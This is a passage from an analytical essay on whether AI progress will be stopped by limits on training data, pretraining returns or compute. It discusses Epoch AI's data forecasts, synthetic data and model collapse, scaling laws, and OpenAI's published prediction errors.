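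Chance could also produce much of the pattern. If someone assigned the six "practice" labels to the twelve walls at random, five or more would land on the seven fallen walls about 12 percent of the time. Recoding processors brings the number of labels to seven and raises the figure to 31 percent.

A working alternative existed for five of the fallen walls and two of the standing ones, which also gives a ratio of 1.8. Multiplying this by the practice marker's 3.6 would give 6.4, but it would count the same evidence twice, because the two markers agree in eleven of the twelve rows. Both mostly reflect whether people estimated a limit from the state of an industry or derived it from a law or definition.

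### What was visible beforehand

Someone classifying a new forecast can tell whether the limit belongs to a method once they have defined the function. Prices and research budgets give a rough idea of the incentive. They can also identify alternatives that already work, but the one that eventually succeeds may not be among them. Crookes, for example, knew about the electric arc but could not have known about Haber's catalyst.

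The parameters and the people who control them are also written down from the start, at least when the forecaster publishes the calculation. Which of them is weakest usually becomes clear only later. This is a problem for the twelve-case table, because whoever fills in its last column already knows what happened. Henderson points out how convincing such hindsight can be. If X-rays or electron beams had replaced optical lithography on schedule, historians could have described a steady move to shorter wavelengths, with an end predictable from the Rayleigh formula. The 1977 calculation would have looked like sound physics, and nobody would have asked about depth of focus.

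Coding forecasts before their outcomes are known avoids the problem. Epoch AI's forecast of a GPU plateau is a good candidate, since its weakest assumption is probably the number of transistors per core, which is a design practice. With that coding, starting from even odds and updating on the twelve cases gives a 64 to 78 percent chance that GPUs pass the predicted ceiling. The forecast's dates mean this can be checked by about 2035.

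## Is AI running out of training data?

Epoch AI's predicted plateau for GPUs would limit how much computation developers can afford for training. A shortage of text might limit training sooner. Developers have trained each generation of language models on far more text than the one before. Most of that text comes from the public web, which is growing much more slowly than the training datasets. If both trends continue, a single training run will eventually use all the text on the public web.

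### The forecast of 2022

*Will we run out of ML data?*, a 2022 Epoch AI paper by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, estimated that developers would use up the world's high-quality text around the middle of 2024, and its 90 percent range ended in 2025.

Nobody had a list of all the good text in the world, so *Will we run out of data?* (2022) started from what developers were already using. It reported that three well-known training sets were about half filtered web pages and other writing by internet users. Books made up 15 to 20 percent and scientific papers 10 to 20 percent, with smaller shares of code and news. Because books, papers and public code are easier to count than web pages, the study estimated how much of each existed and assumed that together they would make up 30 to 50 percent of an ideal training set. That gave a total of about 9 trillion words of good text, growing by 4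 to 5 percent a year.

The largest training set at the time had about 2 trillion words, and training sets had been doubling in size every 16 months. At that rate, the largest would reach 9 trillion words in about three years. The researchers' fuller model gave a slightly earlier date.

The 2022 paper "Will we run out of data?" predicted that lower-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050. The paper said it was unrealistic to assume that current trends would continue without major innovations, and it estimated a roughly 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

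### The revision of 2024

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) published a revision under the paper's original title. They raised their estimate of the usable stock from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and moved the likely date of running out to 2028. The increase came mainly from two findings by other researchers rather than from growth of the internet. Carefully filtered web pages could train models better than curated books and papers, which multiplied the estimate by five. A model could also go over the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied it by another two to five. Together these findings account for a 10- to 25-fold increase, out of a total of about thirtyfold.

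The revision also calculated demand from compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind had found that developers get the most from a fixed amount of compute, C, by using about 20 tokens for each parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives

D = √(20C / 6)

For a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, D is about 400 trillion tokens, roughly what the researchers expected the stock to be by 2028. Because D grows with the square root of compute, 100 times as much compute requires only ten times as much text.

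Developers often use more training tokens per parameter than recommended, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about ten times the recommended number. This practice, called overtraining, means the supply of text would run out sooner.

| Forecast | Estimated stock | Used up by | Status in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, high-quality text | 9 trillion words | 2024 | Training sets passed this size on time and kept growing |
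| 2022, low-quality text | about 700 trillion words | 2032 to 2040 | Not due |
| 2024, recommended ratio | 300 trillion tokens | 2028 (range 2026 to 2032) | Open |
| 2024, five times the ratio | 300 trillion tokens | 2027 | Not due |
| 2024, 100 times the ratio | 300 trillion tokens | 2025 | No disclosed run came close |

The 2022 forecast predicted demand for training data well but underestimated the supply. In 2024, the year the researchers had named, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (about 12 trillion words), which was more than the forecast's estimate of the stock. Developers did not run out, because they could use more kinds of text than the researchers had counted. Meta reported about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout in 2025, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion.

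Trinity Large's developers generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by having a model rephrase web pages. If all of that went into training, people wrote only about 9 trillion of the model's training tokens, close to the 2022 estimate of the total stock of high-quality text. This favours the forecast, but rephrasing also cleans up messy pages, so developers might do it even if they had plenty of text.

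The 2024 forecast can't be judged yet. Llama 4 Scout was trained on 40 trillion tokens, about a seventh of the estimated stock, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their training sets, and one of them could be much closer to using it all. Experts also disagree about the size of the stock. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of researchers, gives about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet, a thirtieth of Epoch AI's figure. Most of the gap comes from what counts as high quality and whether the estimate includes repeated passes over the same text.

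### Sutskever's fossil fuel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument in December 2024, in a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He argued that compute keeps growing as chips improve and companies build bigger clusters, but data does not, because there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI. "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more," he said (quoted in Yu and Xiong, 2026, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*).

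Sutskever's analogy between training text and oil is apt in that people built up the text over decades and developers can collect it only once. But developers can train on the same text again, whereas burning oil destroys it. He also didn't say how much text there is, so his claim is harder to check than Epoch AI's. He concluded that pretraining as people knew it would end, and he suggested agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers as possible successors.

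Elon Musk claimed in early 2025 that AI had exhausted all human data, but OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes this. In September 2026, *The End of AI Exponentiation* (Kebande, 2026) still listed "peak data" among the main obstacles to AI progress, but gave no new measurement of it.

### Training on the same text again

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, varying how often each text came round. Up to about four passes, repeated text was nearly as good as new text. After that, each pass added less. They fitted a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth:

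effective text = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

Training a language model on the same text four times is as useful as training it once on 3.7 times as much distinct text. Ten passes are equivalent to 7.8 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16.4 times.

Yu and Xiong's experiments suggest that even this is optimistic. They trained small models on very little text, repeating it until the models stopped improving after 13 to 18 passes. Measured by accuracy on tests, the repetition was worth 5 to 8 times the original text, while the formula gives 9 to 11. Muennighoff and colleagues measured prediction error instead, which may explain some of the difference.

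Developers do train on the same text more than once. The source table in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) implies a training run of about 23 trillion tokens, with two to six passes over some data sets.

### Rewriting it

Instead of training on the same page again, developers can have a language model rewrite it. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Since then it has become a routine part of pretraining. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on one of its open models, describes using five prompts to rewrite web pages from 110 snapshots of the internet, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70 percent of that model's 12.5-trillion-token training set came from Nvidia's public collection.

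Yu and Xiong tested how far rewriting can stretch a small corpus. They gave a model a tenth of the recommended text and used two kinds of rewriting. Rephrasing changes the wording and cleans up errors. Reformatting turns a passage into another format, such as a question and answer. For example, a sentence about where a forecasting method came from becomes a question about its origin.

The main model first trains on the original text and a batch of rewrites until it stops improving. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the generator, a separate model that produces the rewrites, rewarding it for good prose, faithfulness to the source, and passages the main model has not yet learned. The generator rewrites the whole corpus again, and training resumes.

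A model with 2 billion parameters averaged 54.5 percent accuracy on nine tests with repeated text and 58.6 percent with rewritten text. Rewriting substituted for 3.4 times as much new text as repetition did. The ratio was 3.7 for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 5.2 for one with 400 million.

Training on fresh human text of the same total length gave a score of only 57.8 percent, lower than training on the rewrites. This is suspicious because the rewrites are supposed to add no outside information. Much of their advantage came from question-answering tests, which resemble the reformatted text. On HellaSwag, which tests predicting how a passage continues, fresh text scored higher, 56.5 percent to 53.9. The researchers also steered the generator with a reference set made of task examples. They warn that the comparison is not like for like, but report that the gains carried over to held-out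 ordinary text and harder tests.

The advantage over repetition may also not hold at larger scales. It shrank as the models in this experiment grew, and Trinity Large has 200 times as many parameters as the largest of them.

Larger developers also report gains, though in less detail. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that accuracy on a stand-in for LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, rose from 64.6 to 74.7 when researchers added synthetic legal data to a training run. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes trials with extra text in Indian languages, some of it translated by a model. A 10 percent share brought substantial gains, and increasing the share further added progressively less.

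### Model collapse and the reply to it

Training models on the output of other models can go badly wrong. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model released by Meta on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

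Models trained on text from earlier models write more predictably with each generation, because rare facts drop out while common phrases survive. If a fact appears in one sentence in a million, a generated set of a million sentences will miss it 37 percent of the time, and a model trained on that set cannot learn it.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers would not throw away the original text. In a simple statistical model, linear regression, they compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. With replacement, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations. When they kept everything, the error was at most

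1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times its original size, and that sum never exceeds 1.65. They found the same contrast in small language and image models.

However, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues later showed, also for regression, that if a fixed share of the data is synthetic and flawed, adding more data eventually stops helping. Mixing in real data prevents the runaway decline that Shumailov saw, but it may not keep a model improving as its training set grows. How much this matters depends on how flawed the synthetic text is. Yu and Xiong's generator reformatted text faithfully 35 percent of the time before training and 96 percent after. When they removed the reward for faithfulness, the value of the rewritten text fell by more than half.

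AI developers have models rewrite human-written pages instead of writing freely, as the model did in Shumailov's experiment. Developers still need a way to tell good output from bad. After Nvidia's researchers started training Nemotron 3 Nano, they found that their quality filters had given high scores to translated advertisements and small talk.

### Pictures, messages and paid writers

Epoch AI's researchers count an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens. At that rate, their 2022 estimate of 8 to 23 trillion images on the internet comes to between 240 and 690 trillion tokens, about as many as the text. Thirty tokens is probably too many. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph, and that developers would need new techniques to learn much from it.

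Private writing is a larger source of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that adding the indexed web could bring the total to 3 quadrillion. They calculated that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly. Hubbert's extra 50 billion barrels of oil delayed his predicted peak by only five years for the same reason. Using people's messages would also be a serious breach of privacy, and rival companies own different parts of the data. Developers do buy some of what they need, and in 2024 PBS reported that they were paying for text from Reddit and news organisations.

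AI developers could also pay people to write more. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### Tasks that a computer can mark

For some tasks, developers don't need human examples because a computer can check the answer. It can run tests on a program, for example, or verify every step of a mathematical proof. Developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts become the training data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go in 2017 entirely by playing against itself. The supply of such data depends on compute and on how many good problems developers can set, not on how much people have written.

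*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, suggests that developers may get past a shortage of text fairly smoothly by using data that models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. Many of the recent achievements it lists are in fields where a computer can check the work, such as formal proofs, faster matrix multiplication and translating a large program into another programming language.

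### How the four markers apply

The limit that Epoch AI forecast applies only to learning by imitating text that people have written. AlphaZero, for example, learned without human games. Alternatives such as repeating text, rewriting it and training on tasks with checkable answers already work at scale. AI laboratories also have strong incentives to get past the limit. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues noted that the leading laboratories spent far less on data than on compute, which left them plenty of room to spend more.

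The assumptions behind the forecast are also mostly about practice, the kind that was the weakest point in most of the walls that fell.

| Assumption | Who controls it | How it has moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which text is good enough | Developers | Fivefold increase in the estimated stock between 2022 and 2024 |
| Number of passes over the text | Developers | Two to six for some data sets in 2026 |
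| Tokens per parameter, 20 | Developers | About 200 for Llama 3 70B |
| New high-quality text each year | Writers and publishers | Assumed growth of 4 to 5 percent |

The weakest assumption is that the stock of training data is fixed. Epoch AI's own estimate of that stock rose thirtyfold in two years, mainly because researchers learned to use text that already existed.

The number of tokens per parameter can move in either direction. Overtraining uses up the text sooner, while a developer short of text can build a larger model and train it on the same amount. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could be worth up to 100 times more compute at the recommended ratio. It can't go on indefinitely, as the DeepMind formula shows:

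error = E_min + A / N^α + B / D^β

A larger N shrinks the second term, but the third stays where it is as long as D is fixed.

### Where nobody can check the answer

A real limit is most plausible in work that a computer cannot mark. *International AI Safety Report 2026* names creative writing, strategic planning and coming up with scientific hypotheses as areas where errors could compound from one generation of synthetic data to the next. No test can establish whether a business strategy was wise, because the outcome may take years to arrive and will be affected by luck. For such judgements, models may have to learn mainly from what experienced people have written.

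The ways around the limit are much weaker here. The gains from repetition level off, and rewriting can only bring out what is already in the text. Text is also scarce in some fields, and *R1-SyntheticVL* (2026) describes medical and safety-sensitive data as inherently hard to obtain. The remaining routes all need someone to judge which outputs are good, and expert judgement is slow and expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that checking an answer may prove easier than producing one for some of these tasks, which could let models train without known answers, but calls this largely theoretical.

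Nvidia's legal result is a weak counterexample, because a benchmark can score only questions with agreed answers and so measures little of the advice a lawyer gives when the law is unclear. The lack of agreed answers also makes a limit hard to detect in fields that depend on judgement. If nobody can mark the answers reliably enough to train a model, they will also struggle to show that it has stopped improving.

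## Did pretraining hit a wall?

People also had reasons other than a shortage of text for thinking that pretraining was finished. In November 2024 The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that leading AI companies were getting less improvement from bigger pretraining runs than they had hoped. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, beat GPT-4 by a smaller margin than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied online that there was no wall. The two sides were often arguing about different things, because "pretraining has hit a wall" can mean any of three claims:

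- The scaling law broke. Extra compute no longer lowers a model's prediction error as fast as the formula predicts.
- The returns became too small to pay for. The formula still works, but developers can get more for their money elsewhere.
- Larger runs failed for engineering reasons. Developers could not get training to work properly at the next scale.

Each of these would lead to the same disappointing product, so a weak release can't show which one is true. The reports also gave no level or date at which progress would stop.

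### Diminishing returns in the scaling law

In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that prediction error fell roughly in proportion to compute^(−0.05). With that exponent, each tenfold increase in compute takes about 11 percent off whatever removable error is left, so an error of 1 falls to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71. Halving it takes

2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰

or about a million times the compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a sense of that scale. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which probably nobody had completed by late 2025, would equal about a million repeats of the run that produced GPT-2 in 2019.

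The exponent is small partly because extra compute must be split between a bigger model and more text. If error falls as N^(−α) with the number of parameters N and as D^(−β) with the number of training tokens D, the best split gives an exponent of αβ/(α + β). When α and β are equal, this is half of either one.

The compute needed to halve the removable error depends heavily on the exponent. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) uses an exponent of 0.063. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the removable error by about 14 percent, and halving it takes about 60,000 times the compute. Lu argues that developers can afford to keep scaling only if chips, algorithms and systems keep becoming more efficient. For a developer that spends the same resources every year, Lu's formula gives a 25 percent drop in removable error over ten years if efficiency doubles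 every two years, and a 14 percent drop if efficiency stays the same.

The scaling law included diminishing returns from the start, so a smaller gain from each extra dollar is not evidence that it broke. Evidence of a break would be a model with higher error than the law predicts for its compute, but developers of the largest models rarely publish error or compute.

### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra

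OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o and 10 times as much per output token. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic.

GPT-4.5 may nevertheless have been about as good as its compute implied. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow tested this with eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Their benchmark scores gave a rough trend of performance against pretraining compute. Assuming GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, tmychow found it on or above that trend. This supports the scaling law only mildly, because OpenAI had two years after GPT-4 to improve its methods, which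 should have put GPT-4.5 above a trend based on compute alone.

Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, also said that no single cluster had enough compute to train GPT-4.5, so the company had to use several. For the next tenfold increase, OpenAI first needed fault tolerance, the ability to keep training when hardware breaks. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a run on 100,000 chips has a failure about every 26 minutes.

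Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. OpenAI was still expanding its research, even though the smaller training run looked like an admission that scaling was over. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so the size of a final training run is a poor measure of total effort.

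Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, a co-leader of Gemini at Google DeepMind, credited the model's improvement to better pretraining and later training. He wrote that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as the team had ever seen, with "no walls in sight", but gave no figures for compute or prediction error. Google had also spent heavily on later training. In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) estimated that Google's 2025 budget for questions in the style of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, was more than $100 million. They thought this explained Gemini 3 Pro's large gain on that exam.

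In 2026 the companies released models that outsiders believe are larger. The table separates what developers said from what others concluded.

| Model | Disclosed by the developer | Inferred by outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Training across several clusters | About ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute |
| GPT-5 | No compute figure | Less training compute than GPT-4.5 |
| Gemini 3 | Better pretraining and later training | Large spending on exam-style questions |
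| Claude Mythos | Price per token about five times that of Claude Opus | A new pretrained model, probably larger |
| GPT-5.5 | Price per token double that of GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's first larger pretraining run since GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Big bets" on pretraining and reinforcement learning | Larger than GPT-5.5, judging by price |

A model's price is a weak guide to its size. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* gives a price of $10 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-5.5 and $75 for GPT-4.5. Better chips and more efficient designs can lower the price of a large model, and the seller also chooses its profit margin, so the price gap doesn't show that Astra is far smaller than GPT-4.5. Statements about training can also be misread. OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia said that GPT-5.5 was trained on a cluster of 100,000 chips, but Kan and colleagues say that only the reinforcement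 learning took place there.

### OpenAI's published prediction errors

Much better evidence appeared on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the prediction errors of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes the measure as a basis for shared safety limits. OpenAI tested the models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The measure, called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token, so a lower value is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

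GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of 37 percent. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which corresponds to 40 percent. OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8, and a score of 0.76 corresponds to 47 percent. OpenAI got its first good results on open mathematics problems after a seemingly small improvement, to a model at about 0.76, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*.

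These figures make the press reports of 2024 look more credible. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that the score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, which scored close to GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released fourteen months later. GPT-4.5's larger training run had therefore lowered the error, even though the product disappointed people.

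*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the data. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If pretraining had hit a wall at OpenAI, it had got past it by early 2026.

The figures can't directly test the scaling law, because OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model. Raschka says he would love to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. The lowest achievable score is also unknown, and the compute needed to improve depends heavily on it. Suppose the exponent is 0.05 and a developer wants to lower the score from 0.91 to 0.76. If the lowest possible score is zero, that takes about 37 times the compute. If it is 0.5, only the part of the score above 0.5 can shrink,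 and reducing that part from 0.41 to 0.26 takes about 9,000 times the compute. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which is closer, or how much better methods reduced the need for compute.

The measure itself also has problems. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10 percent fewer tokens, the same total error averages 1.01 per token instead of 0.91, so a real improvement could look like a flat line. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the chart's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but reports that OpenAI admits the amount of test data is small. Developers could also lower the score by training on a larger share of code, without making the model better at predicting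 other text.

### Why the error fell faster in 2026

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the pretrained model behind GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together. On gw's account, the delay was mostly an engineering failure at one company, and once OpenAI fixed it, the company could apply that research and use the compute it had built up in the meantime. gw offers this as the default explanation until someone finds a better one, not as an established fact.

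OpenAI's explanation is compatible with this. A footnote to Pachocki's post attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI systems automating the research, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But bigger runs probably don't explain all of it. The blogger thezvi thinks the improvement started with GPT-5.3, while Kan and colleagues call GPT-5.5 the first larger pretraining run since GPT-4.5. If both are right, OpenAI had found another way to improve pretraining before the larger run.

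Better data is one possible source of pretraining progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public datasets and training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7, or about 44 together if the two effects multiply. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, millions of times less than the largest commercial runs, so the relative contributions of data and recipes may differ at commercial scale.

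### What carried capability forward

GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, even though its pretraining was hardly better by OpenAI's measure. Most of the difference came from later training and from longer reasoning when the model answers. In September 2024, two months before the reports of a wall, OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Reinforcement learning makes the chains that end in correct answers more likely, so the model learns habits such as checking a result or trying another approach. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, OpenAI reported average scores of 12 percent for GPT-4o and 74 percent for o1.

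These methods also took little compute at first. Epoch AI estimated that developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything afterwards. At that ratio, tripling the later training adds only about 2 percent to the total. Epoch AI thought this helped at least as much as tripling the pretraining, and that the new methods could cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth. In its illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, and only $2 million on later training.

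Small models could therefore beat much larger ones on some tasks. *how to update if pre training is dead*, a LessWrong discussion, estimates that GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model. The DeepSeek model was still much better at competition mathematics.

Scaling up later training could not stay cheap for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for it tenfold every four months. If they started at 1 percent of the pretraining budget, they would match that budget after eight months. Scaling up either one would then cost about the same, so Epoch AI expected developers to return to bigger pretraining runs. Its forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 fits the fall in OpenAI's prediction error, though OpenAI has not confirmed that GPT-6 used more.

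The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, shows how much reasoning models added. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-5 at 150. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's LessWrong thread begun in 2024, notes that the best score started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. This speedup came while journalists were reporting a wall and OpenAI's pretraining score was flat.

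The credit is much harder to divide between pretraining and later training at other companies, because nobody outside them has comparable figures. A better pretrained model also gets more out of later training, so the split depends on which improvement is counted first. As a made-up example, suppose capability is a pretraining score multiplied by a later-training score. If the first rises from 1 to 2 and the second from 1 to 3, capability rises from 1 to 6. Pretraining added 1 point if it is counted first and 3 if it is counted second, and neither order is more correct. Developers can make the split even less clear by using a large model to write training data for a smaller one.

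Anyone who credits Anthropic's recent gains to bigger pretraining runs would need to rule out two other explanations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI systems doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. It drew on internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause: large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic about a year later than OpenAI. On the public index, each company sped up about twofold once, at different times.

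### The case for a real limit

The best-known sceptics argue that a lower prediction error or a higher benchmark score does not necessarily bring the abilities people want. They do not claim that prediction error has stopped falling.

Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who had declared peak data, made this argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He said models did very well on tests but generalised much worse than people. For example, a coding model might fix one bug but introduce a second, then bring back the first when it fixes the second. One explanation he offered was that companies design reinforcement-learning tasks with the public tests in mind.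 Kan and colleagues describe Google setting aside a budget for exam-style questions, which is the kind of behaviour he meant.

In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities, like Moore's law, and could stop holding. He also objected that they measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. This second objection is sound but limited. Pachocki himself says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. But Marcus did not specify the level or date at which scaling would stop working, and GPT-4 arrived a year later with large improvements.

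Yann LeCun, who was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, offers a mathematical argument. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, and can never recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun argues that if a model has a 1 percent chance of error on each token and can't recover from errors, the chance that a 1,000-token answer is correct is about 0.00004, so long answers should almost always be wrong. Reasoning models have undermined the assumption that errors are permanent, since they can notice a mistake and go back. The mathematics results that Pachocki describes are strong evidence of this, because a single wrong step can ruin a proof. Proofs are less useful for answering LeCun's other main objection, that text contains too little information about the physical world and that a system needs to learn from video and other sensory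 data to understand it.

Doubts about scaling remain common outside the companies. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reports that an expert panel at Stanford wrote in November 2026 that scaling was hitting limits. Twelve days after Constantin's article, OpenAI published its models' prediction errors. These weaken the claim that pretraining has stopped improving, but they don't test Sutskever's complaint about generalisation, because a model can get better at predicting OpenAI's code and still be unreliable at unfamiliar work.

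### Outcomes for the three claims

Before the outcome was known, all four markers suggested that a pretraining limit would fall. Pretraining is one way to make models more capable, and products using another, reinforcement learning with long reasoning, were already on sale. The companies had an enormous incentive to continue. The weakest assumptions behind the predicted limit concerned practices that developers could change.

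| Claim | Weakest assumption | Outcome by November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scaling law broke | Practice: developers had really been scaling up | Extended, on OpenAI's measure of error |
| Returns too small to pay for | Practice: later training stays much cheaper | Bypassed in 2024 and 2025, then pretraining resumed |
| Engineering failures at larger scale | Practice: same clusters and training software | Extended at OpenAI |

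The verdict on the scaling law is provisional because no outsider knows both the prediction error and the training compute of the largest models. If a developer's 2026 gains came from better data, it could have moved to a better curve while the old one flattened. The available evidence still favours the law. GPT-4.5 was roughly on trend by tmychow's test, and it had a lower prediction error than the smaller models OpenAI released around the same time.

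The claim about cost was the most accurate of the three, but only for about a year. During that time, a dollar spent on reinforcement learning improved models more than a dollar spent on pretraining, and OpenAI acted accordingly. This happened because a cheaper method had appeared, not because the scaling law had changed. The method's advantage shrank as developers spent more on it.

The engineering claim rests mostly on gw's reconstruction, on Kan and colleagues, who call GPT-4.5 a failure, and on what OpenAI's engineers said about running the model. The claim may not apply to Google or Anthropic, which have published no comparable record of their pretraining.

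How a forecaster should score the 2024 reports that pretraining had hit a wall depends on how the function is defined. A forecaster who defined it as lower prediction error in the models OpenAI releases would have recorded little progress from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, apart from GPT-4.5. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, rose faster in the second half of that period.

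## Will chips, power or money stop the growth of AI training compute?

A larger training run needs more chips, electricity and money. Since 2018 forecasters have warned that one of these would run short. Yet the largest known runs have grown about 1,600-fold, from 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025.

### Forecasts from 2018 to 2022

In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a roughly tenfold increase each year. OpenAI expected this growth to last several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough. The hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so absolute limits seemed far away.

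In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how soon the growth in training compute would become unaffordable. Compute was growing tenfold a year while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The largest at the time, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, cost about $10 million. Carey assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP. Companies could then follow the trend until 2022 or early 2023, and the government until 2023 or 2024. Specialised chips might extend the trend, but to no more than ten years in all.

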